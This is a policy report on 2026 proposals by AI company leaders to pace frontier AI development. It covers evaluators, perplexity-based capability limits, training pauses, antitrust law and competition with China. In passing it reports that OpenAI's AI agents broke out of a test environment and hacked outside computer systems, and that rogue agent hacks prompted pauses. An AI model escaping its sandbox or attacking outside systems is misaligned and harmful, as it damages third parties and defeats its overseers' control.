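1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
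3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington called it a hoax. Endorsing the essay committed a rival to very little, since the second step would bind a company only once the others had agreed to it.

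On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block releases, and even training inside a company, if a model posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Parekh, he wants the federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, whereas several large AI companies have sought federal preemption of state laws.

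On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

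### Measuring a limit

A capability limit needs a numerical measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on November 22. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and perplexity measures how uncertain the model still is. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to a loss of about 1.39. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

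Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss would make a poor limit by itself. Loss covers only the first stage of training, not the second, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also thought companies could easily game a limit on loss and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A company could, for example, stop the first stage just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

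In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives a rough estimate of how much progress such a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time. Their scores on a broad capability index rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies working under a cap would have more reason to improve their models in other ways. Such a cap might slow AI down, but it could not do what Altman and Brockman want, which is to hold AI at a chosen level relative to people.

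### What the companies have actually done

The two companies had taken these steps by early December:

| Company | Step | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer | August |
| Anthropic | Paused some advanced training temporarily | Disclosed by September 2 |
| OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | September |
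| Anthropic | Agreed to outside assessment by the evaluation group METR | October |
| Anthropic | Delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January | Announced November 30 |
| Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors | Announced November 30 |
| Anthropic | Paused general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve | Announced November 30 |

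Safety incidents prompted both the August pause that Fortune (2026) reported and the pause that Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Neither company paused under an agreement with the other. Parekh notes that Anthropic calls its newer measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would buy:

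| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement. The six-week training delay has an even smaller effect, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model somewhat understates this effect, but it is small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, using the AI models they already have.

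The mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's first essay to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought "slow to 85" would have been more accurate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026)). He supposes that dangerous capabilities might be six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, even if all capability research stopped during each one. The best defense of the short wait is that Anthropic is testing a method that a law could later extend. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, thinks the practice is useful for that reason.

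In the clearest reciprocal step so far, OpenAI published its loss figures and Anthropic published its own in response. This was not really coordination, because the companies only shared information and neither gave up any capability.

### Did public opinion cause the change?

All the main proposals mention society. The employees wrote that "society at large" might need to buy time. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say" in how people use AI and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Altman and Brockman said society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. These statements imply that the public should help decide, not that the companies are doing what the public has already asked for.

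Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked outside computer systems. He did not give public opinion as a reason.

The polls support his account. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between February and late September, so opinion did not shift before the leaders did. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, Americans on average already supported government regulation to slow AI down. Yet Amodei says that pausing or slowing made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to learn much from. Public support that already existed in 2023 can't by itself explain why he changed his mind three years later.

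It may have made changing his mind easier. Company leaders knew about the public's hostility. In April, Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) described an alleged firebomb attack on Altman's home and showed how differently the industry's leaders were presenting AI. In June, Amodei called opposition to data centers "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also thought that many AI policies, including testing before release, appealed to people of different political views as common sense. An executive who believes this has little reason to fear that calling for caution will make the company unpopular.

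Other explanations fit the timing better:

- **Faster progress.** OpenAI said the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This fits both the dates and the content of the proposals, which concentrate on AI that builds better AI.
- **Employee pressure.** Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation on September 8, four days before Amodei's essay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade (Fortune (2026)). But Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Pachocki had called for caution two days before the resignation, so the leaders were not simply giving in to their staff.
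- **Fear of harsher law.** Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September, too late to explain the July statement. The threat of legislation may have influenced the November outline. By then Democrats had won both chambers, and Casar wanted to ban recursive self-improvement. Amodei's waiting period would restrict the same activity but let it continue.
- **Commercial advantage.** A slowdown that keeps every company in its place suits the leader. It also suits a company that is behind and would like the leader to stop. Since almost any competitor could have a commercial motive, this explanation doesn't tell us much about why they all spoke up in the same few months.

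Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays. This suggests that investors didn't regard the delays as a disaster, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

Faster progress and the July incident probably did the most to change the leaders' minds. Public opinion is more likely to have influenced the November outline, through the election, although few votes were about AI regulation. The influence of public opinion on the companies' language is easier to see.

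### Competing to be the company that keeps humans in charge

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that AI leaders disagreed over whether people should eventually let superintelligent AI make decisions for them. Some people at Anthropic reportedly thought that sufficiently advanced AI could take over some decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned against a "handover" of society and that Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

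Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story.

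These executives were competing over who could most credibly oppose giving up human control, and none publicly argued for it. Large majorities in the AP-NORC and AIMS surveys also wanted humans to stay in control. Altman had already said three weeks before the Axios report that people should always be in control of the future, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. Five days after the report, OpenAI used almost the same words as the title of its proposal.

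Competing for a popular position can help companies coordinate if it leads them to make the same public commitment, because any company that breaks it will look bad. But "human control" is vague enough for every company to accept without changing anything. Amodei makes the phrase more precise by distinguishing between letting AI govern people, which he opposes, and letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software without help, which he thinks is clearly desirable in many cases. The difficult cases are in between. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, and a company can hand over its coding, and then much of its research, without ever deciding to let AI govern anyone.

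Amodei describes a more useful kind of competition in his November essay. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is an example of the market and reputational channel in which the public is very small, a few thousand people with scarce skills. Amodei is not a neutral witness to Anthropic's influence, but the mechanism is plausible.

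### Checking whether a company has slowed down

Even if every company sincerely wants to slow down, they still have to define what they are slowing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider a limit on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. A definition is useful only if cutting the activities it covers slows progress, if it still works when companies relabel their activities, and if experts can agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three conditions, but then the company could not move its spare computing power to safety research. Any narrower definition gives the company some reason to relabel its capability research.

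Anthropic's 14-day wait already has this problem. The company may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day, but not for research that makes future models more capable. An experiment that teaches a model to find security flaws could count as either. Embedded evaluators might settle such cases if they can see what employees see and have no reason to please the company.

### Rivals outside the agreement

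Some American companies might also refuse to join. On the day the employees published their statement, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a few powerful companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). Someone who believes this may see an agreement among the leading companies as adding to that danger.

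Chinese companies are a larger obstacle. Amodei says the American leaders are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait would delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese companies did not slow down, this delay would use up 29% to 83% of a 6- to 12-month lead. A one-year wait could use up all of it.

Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while pursuing cooperation on safety. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must stay ahead, and that their advantage in computing power depends partly on export controls. The controls could allow time for a slowdown at home, but they could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate, since it would be accepting safety limits from a rival that is trying to hold it back.

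Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown can't be long enough. He expects that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and seems to expect this to take less time. Much of their disagreement about China is therefore about how long safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, the American lead may last for a good part of that time, but if it takes a decade, any adequate agreement will have to include China.

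### The antitrust problem

American law also discourages competitors from agreeing to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to produce less is one of the clearest examples. An agreement to slow down could look like such a deal because it would mean fewer or later products. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

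Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety testing. In 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

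The first lawsuit came on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the law generally protects competitors who ask the government for new rules, even together. Much of what the July signatories and Amodei wrote was such a request. OpenAI took a greater risk when it called for work on shared standards with other companies "now, with or without government support" (OpenAI).

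The suit also shows that popular support for a slowdown gives a company little legal protection. Even if most Americans want slower progress, a few customers who want better chatbots sooner can still sue.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect ordinary collusion, for example if companies used safety talks to delay cheaper products. Guidance avoids that risk, but it only describes what regulators consider acceptable, so subscribers could still sue.

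The legislation in Amodei's November outline would solve the problem more completely than a voluntary agreement on capability limits, because companies that obey the same law don't need to agree with one another. But Congress would have to pass it, and Congress has so far failed to pass even rules with broad support.

### Conditions that make cooperation likelier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each condition corresponds to a number in the two-company race described earlier, in which each company gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This report adds the examples from 2026.

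| Cooperation is likelier when… | Effect in the race | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trust each other to be careful | Raises the expected chance of a careful rival | Embedded evaluators |
| Both gain more from being careful | Raises the 3 | Safety research that every company can use |
| A careful company loses less if its rival races | Raises the 0 | Export controls, when the rival is Chinese |
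| A company gains less by racing alone | Lowers the 5 | A legal wait before a new model can help build the next |
| Both lose more by racing | Lowers the 1 | Safety incidents that hurt the whole industry |

The conditions work better together. If racing alone is still worth 5, a company does better by racing, however much it trusts its rival. Suppose a legal wait reduces that value to 2.5, because the company can't use its lead to pull further ahead. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, being careful is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 1.5*q*. Being careful is then the better choice when *q* is above two-thirds. Evaluators who raised a company's confidence in its rival from 50% to 70% would therefore change its decision, which they could not do without the wait.

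Public pressure can lower both payoffs for racing, the 5 and the 1, by penalizing companies that race. But it does little to help companies trust each other, because voters can't see whether a company has secretly used a model. Giving companies better evidence about each other could also help customers and legislators direct their pressure at whichever company had broken its word.

### Who should set the pace?

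The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but doesn't think an AI company's chief executive should design the rules for AI companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after the September essay, he argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

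Karpf's best argument concerns the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that misbehave, whereas evaluators invited by a company are there on its terms. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers they work with, many will eventually apply to join the company, and if the AI industry's funders match those salaries, the evaluators won't be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at Enron.

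Amodei's November outline addresses part of this. It would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would give the government power to block a dangerous model. He had already asked governments in September to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, so it is not quite fair to say he wants the industry to regulate itself. But a legal right of access doesn't determine who pays the evaluators or where they work next. Bank supervisors are public employees, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be government inspectors paid well enough to stay.

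David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November outline "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, so rules that require them can protect large companies from new competitors. Amodei had said in September that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when critics called it capture. He also answers the accusation by limiting the outline's proposed duties to companies at or near the frontier.

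That exempts most start-ups, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, the kind of competitor a dominant company would most like to burden. The waiting period is harder to explain as capture. It applies when a company has a model much more capable than earlier ones, so the company with the best model would usually have to wait first, while rivals used the time to catch up.

Karpf and Sacks both distrust rules that Anthropic helps to write, but Karpf wants the government to be tougher on the whole industry, while Sacks works for a president who opposes slowing down. A legislature could answer Karpf's objection by writing stricter rules than Amodei proposed, with public inspectors and penalties that companies can't negotiate. The limits could also come from outside the industry, through a global citizens' assembly like the one Landemore proposes. Sacks's objection would apply less to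 rules that the companies had opposed, but the companies would have more reason to fight those rules.
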